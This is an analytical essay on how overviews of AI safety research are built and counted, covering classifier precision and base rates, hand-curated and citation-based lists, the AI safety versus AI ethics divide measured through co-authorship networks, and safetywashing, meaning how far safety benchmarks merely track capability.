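There is no good reason to expect the test scores to hold for the whole database, because safety research is so rare there. Suppose that 20,000 of 1,000,000 AI papers, or 2%, are safety work. A classifier with 80% recall finds 16,000 of these and misses 4,000. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also wrongly selects 9,800 of the 980,000 papers on other subjects. The list then has 25,800 papers, of which only 62% are safety work.

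The cause is the base rate, the share of safety papers in the whole collection. For every safety paper there are 49 others, and each is a chance to make a mistake. If half of all AI papers were about safety, the same classifier would produce a list in which almost 99% belonged. With the base rate at 2%, the quality of the list depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Papers wrongly selected | Length of the list | Share that belongs |
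|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 980 | 16,980 | 94% |
| 0.5% | 4,900 | 20,900 | 77% |
| 1% | 9,800 | 25,800 | 62% |
| 2% | 19,600 | 35,600 | 45% |

Better recall barely raises the share of flagged papers that belong on the list. If the classifier found 90% of the safety papers and still had a false-positive rate of 1%, that share would rise only from 62% to 65%.

False positives can also distort trends. Suppose that AI research doubles to 2,000,000 papers while safety research stays at 20,000. The classifier now selects 19,800 papers by mistake, and the list grows to 35,800. Anyone who relied on it would wrongly report that safety research had grown by 39%.

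False positives can't explain most of the growth in the Almanac. ETO reports that safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, while AI research as a whole grew by 121%. False positives should grow roughly as fast as the literature they come from, so they probably made safety research appear to grow more slowly than it did.

The same arithmetic shows why 73.1% isn't a reliable estimate of the Almanac's precision. ETO's published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were safety research and the classifier wrongly selected about 13% of the rest. At that rate, the list for 2017–2022 would have included more than 150,000 articles on other subjects. The whole list had only 30,000 articles, so the false-positive rate in use can't be much above 2.5%, even if every article on the list is a mistake.

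The unrelated articles in the test must therefore have been unusually hard to tell apart from safety research. ETO took part of its sample from safety-related conferences, workshops and repositories, which would explain this. Safety research is rarer in the full database, which lowers precision, but the other articles there are easier to reject, which raises it. The test doesn't show which effect is larger.

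Someone could find out by reading a few hundred articles chosen at random from the list. Outsiders could do this too, because ETO's *Documentation* for a second dataset explains how to get the classifier's results for individual works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. Checking recall would take much more work. In the invented example, only about one in 240 rejected papers is a missed safety paper, so a reader would have to go through thousands of rejections to find a few dozen.

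### Selection by hand

Arb Research started from a far smaller pool, a much larger share of which was relevant. According to the *Methodology* page for its 2025 review, the team collected arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. It also went through the Alignment Forum, Twitter, every post under the AI tag on LessWrong (a related discussion site), four people's lists of links, and several conferences and workshops.

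The compilers' claim to have processed every arXiv paper on alignment depends on these search terms. A paper on how to trick chatbots might contain none of the three phrases. It would still be collected if one of the 120 researchers had written it, but a paper by unknown students would be collected only if somebody linked to it. Searches for a single word, by contrast, return irrelevant papers. The compilers say that after searching for "alignment" alone, they had to remove papers on sequence indexing, where the word has nothing to do with AI safety.

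The team collected around 300 links by hand, then built software to gather more, and ended up with about 3,300 candidates. A language model made a first selection and assigned links to research agendas, but according to *Methodology* this produced "systematic omissions". The team then made the automatic filter cautious and checked everything that passed it by hand. This let them correct papers in the wrong category, but a relevant paper that the filter had removed would stay out unless they found it another way.

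The compilers say in one place that they collected more than 2,000 links and in another that they collected 3,300, so the 700 or so they kept were somewhere between a fifth and a third of the total. They also say that the finished review contains about 800 links. These discrepancies make it hard to calculate an exact selection rate, though they don't matter much to a reader looking for papers.

The compilers divided about 70 agendas among themselves and spent two hours on each "entry". If an entry is an agenda, this stage of the review took about 140 hours, or 12 minutes for each of the 700 links. That is enough time to skim a paper and decide where it goes, but not to check its results. Ten friends in AI safety then reviewed a draft of about 80 pages, and the compilers asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best.

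The team also tried having a language model revise the categories to fit the papers, and tried automatic clustering, which groups papers by similarity. Neither worked well. The model was evidently more useful for narrow tasks, such as extracting a paper's details. *Methodology* says the team gave it one simple task at a time and watched the results closely.

Hand selection should give better precision than ETO's classifier, at least by the compilers' own idea of what belongs. Its recall is unknown because nobody has counted the relevant papers it missed. The compilers warn that leaving out a paper or researcher isn't strong evidence of irrelevance.

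Year-to-year comparisons are also difficult. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The compilers attribute the increase to growth in the field and a more thorough search. They estimate the field grows by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the other 440 probably came from the more thorough search.

### Following citations

Another way to build a list is to start with papers that everyone would include and find the papers that cite them. A forum user named Corm did this in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. Corm asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers. Corm then collected every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. The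 database now has close to 4,000 papers.

A citation search can find papers that a keyword search would miss because they use unusual vocabulary. But the result depends on the first 350 papers. If few of them are about fairness, for example, a fairness paper is unlikely to cite three of them, and Claude assesses only papers that do. Corm acknowledges a bias towards the starting papers, expects gaps in 2020 and 2021, and notes that the method underrepresents blog posts and other work that isn't on arXiv.

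Corm's post doesn't give a written definition of safety either. It relies on Claude's judgement instead, so another model, or a later version of Claude, might select different papers from the same 8,000.

### What the sizes can and cannot show

The overviews differ in length by a factor of more than a hundred:

| Overview | Collection before selection | Work kept | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, current edition | About 2 million AI articles | About 56,000 | 2019–2024 |
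| Corm | About 350 starting papers and 8,000 that cite them | Close to 4,000 | Since 2020 |
| *Mind the Gap!* | 102,329 conference papers | 2,874 on safety alone | 2020–2025 |
| Silva | 69,290 conference papers | 2,182 | 2020–2025 |
| *Shallow review* | 2,000 to 3,300 links | About 700 | December 2024–November 2025 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 2,783 papers | 383 | Up to November 2023 |

The totals aren't directly comparable. Arb Research counts links, some of which lead to forum posts or organisations, and its list covers one year. ETO's list covers six years, but still has about 13 times as many items per year. Some of that gap comes from ETO's broader definition, some from its much larger collection, and some from classifier errors, but their shares can't be worked out from the totals alone.

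Percentages are also hard to compare. Silva found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of papers accepted at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva's definition is much narrower than ETO's, yet the 2025 share is more than twice ETO's. Safety may be more common at those conferences than in all English-language AI research, which is ETO's denominator and includes the nearly 200,000 articles on medicine. The dates matter too, because ETO's figures stop in 2024 and average over several earlier years in which safety research was rarer.

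Similar percentages can also be misleading. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to find 2,874 papers on safety alone. These made up 2.8% of their collection, close to Silva's 3.1% for the whole period. The two studies cover many of the same conferences, but Roytburg and Miller included workshop papers and left out the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest conferences, so the papers counted in each study could be quite different.

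Comparisons over time within one overview are safer if the method stays the same. Silva applied one set of definitions to the same group of conferences throughout, so the rise from 0.5% to 6.4% is reasonable evidence that safety work, as Silva defines it, became more common there. But the model's input was only titles and abstracts, so part of the rise could still come from authors who began to describe familiar research in the language of safety.

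To find out why two overviews differ, a researcher would have to match them paper by paper. Arb Research has published its candidate links as well as its final selection, and ETO's classifications are public for works in OpenAlex. The researcher could take the papers that Arb Research kept and ETO didn't, and check whether each was missing from the database, failed the AI filter or failed the safety classifier. Reading the papers that failed the safety classifier would then show whether they fell outside ETO's definition or were misclassified.

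## Fairness, bias and AI ethics research

Counting AI ethics research can double the length of an AI safety overview. Roytburg and Miller sorted conference papers by vocabulary for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They found 2,874 that used only safety terms such as "reward hacking", 2,959 that used only ethics terms such as "algorithmic fairness", and 609 that used both. ETO counts a good deal of ethics research in the Almanac, and the Safety Conception includes nearly all of it. Arb Research leaves most of it out because it counts only work on future systems.

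People often divide AI ethics and safety researchers into two opposed camps. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that opinion is much more varied and that many people fit neither stereotype. In these stereotypes, "Ethics" people care about discrimination and exploitation, blame society for them, and dismiss talk of powerful AI as hype, while "Alignment" people worry about extinction, treat it as a technical problem, and believe the hype. The division persists in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which describes an ethics community and a safety community, sometimes with alignment as a third.

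### Reasons to leave it out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for well over a decade, told Semafor in 2024 that people need different names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for getting banks' AI to make fair loans. He thinks it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation long focused on existential risk, also asked for precision, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

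Alignment and ethics researchers fear different outcomes. According to Bristow and colleagues, alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while ethics researchers generally consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. A person's view on this affects which problems they find urgent, how much regulation they consider proportionate, and even whether they think people who talk about rogue agents are sincere. The two groups also have different values. Alignment researchers mostly want to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, whereas ethics researchers give priority to people who already bear most of society's burdens.

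Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* and found that the two fields also differ in some of their methods. Ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Only safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, but ethics researchers mostly want explanations to hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent failures.

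Someone who attended a 2024 meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI also told Semafor that a broad definition puts content moderation in the same category as bioweapons. Conservatives might then write off all of AI safety as "woke AI". Yudkowsky guessed, without giving evidence, that people who work on bias were broadening the definition on purpose to kill efforts to prevent extinction. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Semafor that several of the broader issues, such as fraud against older people, had some support from both parties.

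Compilers of overviews also have limited time. If Arb Research's team spends about two hours on each entry, adding a large field would require many more hours or less care per entry. And a student who wants to work on shutdown problems has little use for a long list of papers on credit scoring.

These are reasonable grounds for a narrow, clearly labeled list, but they don't show that ethics research falls outside safety, because the work everyone counts as safety research has no shared methods either. A compiler concerned about readers' convenience could also put the ethics papers in a separate chapter.

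### Reasons to count it

Much ethics research uses the same techniques as safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields work on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Both also study how models represent information using autoencoders, networks that learn to encode data and then reconstruct it. Safety researchers use them to find interpretable concepts, while ethics researchers use them to understand bias. Both fields study what happens when the data changes after training, although safety researchers usually check whether the system still performs well and ethics researchers check whether it is still fair. An overview that covers autoencoders but omits the papers on bias gives an incomplete account of their use.

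The harms are also real, and some are safety issues in the ordinary sense. Bristow and colleagues point out that if "safety" refers only to extinction, then biased policing software isn't a safety issue even for the people it harms. Wang asks "safety for whom?" and compares the White House blueprint, which covers discrimination, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill mainly about mass casualties and severe financial damage. A model could satisfy either one and still cause the kind of harm the other addresses.

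Who gets a voice in policy is a separate issue. In their *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while they cut the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The UK had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on the most advanced models. Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit either present or future dangers. That November, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, which co-hosted the meeting, noted that much safety work leaves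 out community advocacy groups, though they may know things that developers don't.

A fairness paper can be as narrowly technical as a robustness paper, so someone compiling an overview could add many papers on bias metrics and still leave out most of what Lazar and Nelson want. They argue for research on how organisations deploy systems, who can complain and who decides. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* makes a similar argument that even a well-run evaluation of a model can't prevent harm by itself. The harm also depends on where and how people use the model, and the necessary expertise is often outside the company that built it.

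Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study the people who produce safety research. They argue that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, have become one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They describe four places where it forms: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They also note a large amount of funding in 2022 from the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. When someone shared the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, which is part of this community, the replies were mainly about how hard the text was to read.

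If they are right, an overview that starts from a few forums and a list of known researchers partly describes a community. Such an overview can be useful, but its compilers should disclose this, because an official who reads "AI safety" on the cover may assume it covers everyone who works on harm from AI. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the ethics community in any depth, so their paper can't show that safety researchers are unusually closed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say nobody has yet studied AI ethics in the same way.

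### The distraction argument

Critics of AI safety often say that it distracts people from harm that is already happening. As Roytburg and Miller present the argument, existential risks are improbable, and focusing on them takes limited money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, many of them from marginalised groups. On this view, researchers and officials delay justice for those people by putting a speculative danger first.

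Some of the critics whose complaints Bristow and colleagues collected go further. They say that safety advocates have been better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions, and that talk of catastrophe makes hiring easier for companies that are already causing harm.

Some safety researchers dispute that their side has more resources, and others dispute that one side's gain has to be the other's loss. Still others reject the premise that uncontrollable AI is improbable. They say that their critics dismiss the risk without a sound argument, that capabilities are growing unpredictably, and that nobody has a method for ensuring that an AI system's goals are compatible with human ones. If they are right about the danger, concentrating only on present harms would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

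The argument thus depends on how likely catastrophe is and on whether the two kinds of work compete for resources. Competition is plausible for a foundation with a fixed budget or a minister with limited time. It is less plausible for regulation, where both groups support many of the same policy proposals, according to Bristow and colleagues. Bristow and colleagues describe the dispute over resources without trying to settle it, and Roytburg and Miller decline to judge the argument.

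Accepting the argument doesn't settle what an overview should include. If the word "safety" attracts money, ethics researchers lose out when compilers leave their papers out. But Chen fears that they also lose out when they adopt the word, citing an example from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration presented protection for Black Americans against white mobs as a "right to safety" from lawless violence. According to Murakawa, this made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate, and reformers ended up modernising police bureaucracy instead of reducing violence. Chen expects AI audits to have a similar effect. This is only an analogy, but it explains why some ethics researchers might not want to appear in a safety overview.

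Yudkowsky makes much the same argument in reverse. He fears that a word people need for work on preventing extinction will come to mean work on bias instead.

### The scoping argument

Safety researchers and engineers have a different objection to ethics research, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Ethics researchers criticise whole social systems, and their recommendations can be hard for engineers to implement. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right, but an engineer can't tell from it which part of the training process to change.

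This is true of some ethics papers but plainly false of others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found extensive work on fairness metrics, fairness algorithms and the mathematics of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A typical problem, at least as specific as most questions in alignment, is how much accuracy a lender's model loses if it has to approve equally creditworthy applicants from two groups at the same rate.

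Alignment researchers also use vague terms. Bristow and colleagues note that "alignment" doesn't specify whether a system should follow people's goals, preferences, interests or values, whose it should follow, or how to combine them when people disagree. John P. Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, says that "promoting human values" means almost nothing by itself, because liberty and equality are both widely held values and pursuing one can reduce the other. He concludes that when people define ethics so differently, they can agree only on "the tamest of terms".

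The scoping argument also assumes that useful recommendations must be addressed to engineers. But if a welfare office uses a model to cut off benefits and offers no appeal, the remedy may be an appeals process. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* adds that safety engineers have a long history of working with institutional factors like this.

The scoping argument does have some force for an overview of *technical* safety, which can reasonably leave out work on appeals processes and keep work on fairness algorithms. ETO makes roughly this distinction, counting methods that build in a defined notion of fairness but not arguments about what fairness requires. Applied consistently, the scoping argument justifies leaving out only the non-technical part of ethics research.

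### How Roytburg and Miller measured the divide

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers form two separate groups by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four were general machine-learning conferences, five were on language processing, two (AIES and FAccT) specialise in ethics, and one (SaTML) is about secure and trustworthy machine learning.

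The researchers read surveys of AI safety and AI ethics and wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which one graduate researcher from each field then reviewed. About 11,800 papers contained at least one keyword. On 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety list matched 91% of safety papers and the ethics list matched 80% of ethics papers. But the false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen each title and abstract and reject papers whose main topic was neither. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

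The two authors then checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with each other on 111. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, but 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so the figure appears to be the raw agreement rate, and the true kappa would be lower. The keyword test was also somewhat generous, because its safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords.

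Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total number of keywords it matched. A paper with a score of 1 counted as purely safety, one with a score of 0 as purely ethics, and anything in between as mixed. Each author got a score calculated the same way across all their papers.

The choice of lists affects the result a good deal, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that other lists would move the boundary between the camps. "Interpretability", "human feedback" and "truthfulness" are on the safety list, while "hate speech", "misinformation" and "transparency" are on the ethics list. A paper on how to stop a chatbot from producing hate speech might therefore count as pure ethics, although the instructions for the language model give a method for making models less likely to generate harmful content as an example of AI safety. The invented preprint about a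 chatbot that repeats stereotypes would probably count as mixed, since "stereotyping" and "human feedback" are on different lists.

Next they built a co-authorship network, which links any two people who have written a paper together. They kept only authors with at least two papers in the collection, which removed 78% of authors and left 4,564. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people of the same kind, and it was 83.1% overall. Of the links that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

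They interpret the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused" on one field. That can't be right, because 51% of the authors (2,328 of 4,564) were mixed.

### What happened to the mixed authors

The three percentages are consistent if every author is in one field or the other, even though the overall figure is higher than both of the others. Suppose there are 100 links between a safety author and an ethics author. For 73.5% of safety authors' links to stay within safety, there must be about 277 links between safety authors. The same calculation gives about 214 links between ethics authors. That makes 591 links in total, of which 491, or 83.1%, stay within one field.

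A third group of mixed authors, with links of their own, would almost certainly break this match. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they handled these authors, but they can't simply have left them out. They define a pure safety author as someone who has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author as someone who has written only pure ethics papers. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because that paper would have to be both. Without the mixed authors, there would be no links between the two groups, and homophily would be 100%.

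The most likely explanation is that they assigned each mixed author to the side with most of that author's keywords. Someone with three safety papers and two ethics papers would then count as a safety researcher. If she wrote a fairness paper with a colleague who had a similar record, their link would count as a collaboration within safety.

This way of labelling authors also produces some homophily by itself. If there were no camps and everyone wrote three papers on topics decided by coin tosses, two people who shared one paper would still get the same label 62.5% of the time, because that paper counts towards both labels. If they shared two papers, the figure would be 75%. So part of the 83.1% would be there even if nobody preferred to work with people from their own camp.

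Roytburg and Miller compared their results with chance using two null models, which are artificial versions of the network without the pattern being tested. In one, they kept all the links and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but rewired them to random people. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in 1,000 runs of each model. But both models break the connection between a shared paper and its authors' labels, so they can't separate a real divide from the similarity that coauthors automatically get from sharing a paper. A better test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

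A second network, which links papers that share an author, gives better evidence. Each paper's label depends only on its own words, so the automatic effect disappears. Homophily in this network was 71.2%, compared with roughly 50% if topics were random, so researchers at these conferences tend to keep the same vocabulary from paper to paper. Roytburg and Miller didn't compare any other pair of fields, such as robotics and translation, so it is unknown whether these researchers do this more than other specialists.

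### The few authors who connect the fields

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller say that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics. Their results table instead gives a figure for authors. To calculate it, they found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, then counted how many chains ran through the best-connected authors.

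| Chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled at random, the top 5% of people still appear in 86.4% of the chains between the two groups, because a few people with many co-authors connect almost everybody in this network, whatever their subject. The result with the real labels differs by 1.7 percentage points, which is statistically significant but tiny.

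When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains through the top 1% fell to zero. They took this as a sign that exchange between the fields is fragile and depends on a few individuals. The share also fell to zero in both null models. The version in the July 2026 conference proceedings has a revised abstract that omits the claim about removing authors but keeps the sentence about 5% of papers.

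They also counted the pairs of researchers connected by a chain of at most five links. Such chains connected 23.6% of safety–safety pairs, 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs and 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs. The safety–ethics figure was below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, but the average ethics researcher was still a little closer to safety researchers than to other ethics researchers. This looks more like one fairly dense group and one scattered group, with plenty of people in between, than two closed camps.

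Including only conference papers may also distort the result. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they are not peer reviewed, because many later become conference papers, and because a complete search would be impractical. But a good deal of safety research never reaches a conference, so the data omit some of its authors and all their links. The real divide is wider than the measured one if those authors work mostly with each other, and narrower if they often work with ethics researchers.

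### Four ways to handle the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare what the two groups study, not who works with whom. They begin with four ways people deal with the tension. In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they avoid the subject, for example by saying that they only do technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, the two groups share conferences and reports but work on separate agendas, one on fairness and the other on alignment. In critical bridging, they state their disagreements openly and look for problems to work on together.

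Overviews can follow the same patterns. Compilers who leave out ethics research without giving a reason are disengaging, and a survey that confines fairness to one isolated chapter is an example of coexistence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that coexistence lets problems between the fields go unnoticed and leads people to reinvent each other's ideas. A bridging overview would be organised by problem, so a chapter on misleading benchmarks, for example, would include work from both fields.

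To find out whether there are enough shared problems, they collected every paper from AIES and FAccT since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they used the 383 safety papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 labs and various individual researchers. They drew up detailed lists of risks and remedies for each field, and one team member used each paper's title and abstract to assign it up to three categories. For one comparison, the annotator could give safety papers categories from the ethics list and ethics papers categories from the safety list.

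Researchers who compared AI ethics with AI safety found seven kinds of risk that both fields address, including poor interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Other risks were covered almost entirely by one field. Ethics researchers wrote about the use of algorithms to manage workers, environmental inequity and people who can't challenge an automated decision. Safety researchers wrote about outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signals, systems that improve themselves, and collusion between AI agents.

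They also converted each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the two fields year by year. The fields have grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that the abstracts may simply sound more alike because researchers are writing with chatbots.

This is good evidence that the subjects overlap, but weaker evidence of how much. One person assigned the categories, and some, such as "lack of interpretability", are broad enough to cover papers with little in common. The collection method also treats every paper at AIES and FAccT as ethics, even one on blocking jailbreaks, so some of the overlap may be safety research that appeared at an ethics conference.

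Their preference for bridging is based mostly on argument, since they didn't test whether any of the four approaches leads to better research or policy. They admit that confrontation may sometimes be better, because a compromise can let companies look responsible without changing anything.

### What changes when an overview counts it

The effect on the totals is easy to see in Roytburg and Miller's collection:

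| Papers counted | Number | Share of all 102,329 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety vocabulary only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Safety and mixed | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| Safety, mixed and ethics | 6,442 | 6.3% |

A journalist could use the same data to report that safety is under 3% of research at these conferences or more than 6%, depending on whether ethics research is included. The mixed papers add only about a fifth to the safety total. Including ethics research also more than doubles the number of authors, from 9,634 who used only safety vocabulary to 20,690. Of the larger group, 7,264 used only ethics vocabulary, so even an overview that counted the mixed authors would leave them out.

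The safety and ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed also differ in topic. In the safety papers, the most common risks come from badly specified or badly designed systems, and the most common remedies involve robustness. In the ethics papers, discrimination, exclusion and toxicity are by far the most common risks, and fairness and inclusive design are the most common remedies. An overview that combined the two fields would have to give discrimination a prominent place and add sections on harms to workers and the environment, which safety researchers discuss much less.

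Roytburg and Miller complain that international reports on AI safety have neglected bias and fairness, and they cite the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. That edition did cover bias, and their complaint fits the narrower 2026 edition better.

The effect on leading institutions is much less clear, because neither pair of researchers ranks them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data would also be a poor basis for a ranking. They collected most of the safety papers from organisations they had chosen in advance, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, so those organisations would rank near the top almost automatically. They took the ethics papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, regardless of affiliation. University groups that publish heavily there would probably rise in a combined ranking, but companies publish there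 too. A fairer comparison would count authors' affiliations at the general machine-learning conferences, first for safety papers alone and then with ethics papers added.

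## Research that also makes AI systems more capable

Many lists of AI safety research include work that also improves products. Companies want chatbots that follow instructions, handle unusual inputs and flag answers that might be wrong, and they would pay for this work even if nobody had ever worried about dangerous AI. Including it in an overview may therefore mean counting ordinary product development as safety, but the techniques developers use most to keep models from causing harm may be lost if it is left out.

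### Why the same work has two descriptions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case. When people compare two answers from a chatbot, they tend to prefer answers that are correct and clear as well as answers that aren't insulting or dangerous. Training towards those preferences can therefore make the chatbot both more useful and less harmful.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) collects arguments from supporters and opponents of alignment research. Supporters distinguish what a system can do from its "aimability", or how easily people can direct it towards a particular goal. They argue that a powerful system with the wrong goal would be dangerous, so aimability is a safety property. Opponents reply that people prefer intelligent assistants, so trying to satisfy human preferences in effect means trying to build very intelligent AI. They add that these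 preferences are often about code completion, summaries and copy-editing, which makes the work "business alignment".

Robustness research can stop an attacker from tricking a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, and it can also make a self-driving car good enough to sell. People who consider it capabilities research say that a robust system has learned to generalise, which is much of what intelligence means. People who consider it safety research compare it to building up a resistance to poison, which doesn't make a person any smarter.

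A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Calibration helps a human overseer decide which answers to check, but paying customers would want it too.

Interpretability research can also serve both safety and capabilities. Researchers might use a method that finds the part of a model producing wrong answers in long calculations to look for signs of deception, or they might use it only to fix the arithmetic. A lie detector for models is easier to classify as safety research than a general account of how models store facts, because the general account could also help engineers design better models.

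Ren and colleagues call most of these arguments dubious. They think equally plausible arguments exist on both sides and that only measurement can decide between them, though they don't claim that every argument is wrong.

### The rule against advancing general capabilities

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argued in their 2022 paper *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety researchers should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. By this standard, a method that makes a system safer only by making it better at everything shouldn't count as a safety advance. Ren and colleagues summarise the aim as steering development towards systems that are safer than the default path would produce.

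The reasoning behind the rule is partly economic. Companies already have strong reasons to make models more capable, so a safety researcher who does the same adds little and may bring dangerous systems closer. But the rule is hard to apply without a way to tell whether a safety gain is separate from a capability gain.

*Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote with Ren and nine others, defines AI safety, for machine-learning research, as a set of goals that are "empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements". The title refers to the practice of presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. This inclusion rule is very different from the Safety Conception, under which any project that aims to reduce harm counts.

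### One capabilities score from twelve benchmarks

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns them into assistants. All were openly available models from 2024 or earlier, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Falcon, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. They ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

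The researchers first collected each model's scores on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense). They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have the same average and spread, so that tests with more varied scores would not dominate.

They then used principal component analysis to reduce each model's twelve scores to one. If each model is a point with twelve coordinates, one per benchmark, the first principal component is the direction in which the points vary most. A model's capabilities score is its position along that direction, calculated as a weighted sum of its twelve rescaled scores. The capabilities scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen chat model to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral model.

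This number captured 70.8% of the variation in test scores among chat models and 78.3% among base models. Models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others, so a single score is a reasonable summary, though it leaves out almost a third of the variation among chat models.

The researchers then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer. They measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are exactly reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. They also compared safety scores with the amount of computation used to train each model.

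### A toy case with five models

Suppose there are five models, with 1 the least capable and 5 the most capable. Two safety benchmarks rank them as follows, again with 5 the best:

| Capability rank | Safety rank, benchmark A | Safety rank, benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The correlation is 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. On benchmark A, only the third and fourth models' ranks differ, each by one place, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On benchmark B, the differences are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 4 places. Their squares add up to 36, so the correlation is 1 − 216/120, or −0.8.

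A company could probably raise its score on benchmark A just by training a bigger model. Under a strict version of the rule, a paper whose only evidence is a higher score on A wouldn't count as safety research. More capable models tend to do worse on benchmark B, so a paper that showed a higher score on B would count.

Five models are far too few for a real study. They can be ranked in 120 orders, of which five give a correlation of at least 0.9 and eight give −0.8 or lower. Two unrelated rankings would therefore correlate at 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time and at −0.8 or lower about 7% of the time.

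The same problem occurs in real studies. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. The correlation between the benchmarks was −0.64 across seven models, which seemed to show a trade-off, but it was 0.02 across 18 models.

### Which benchmarks tracked capability

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. The main results for chat models were:

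| Subject | Benchmark or measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 0.79; 0.62 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
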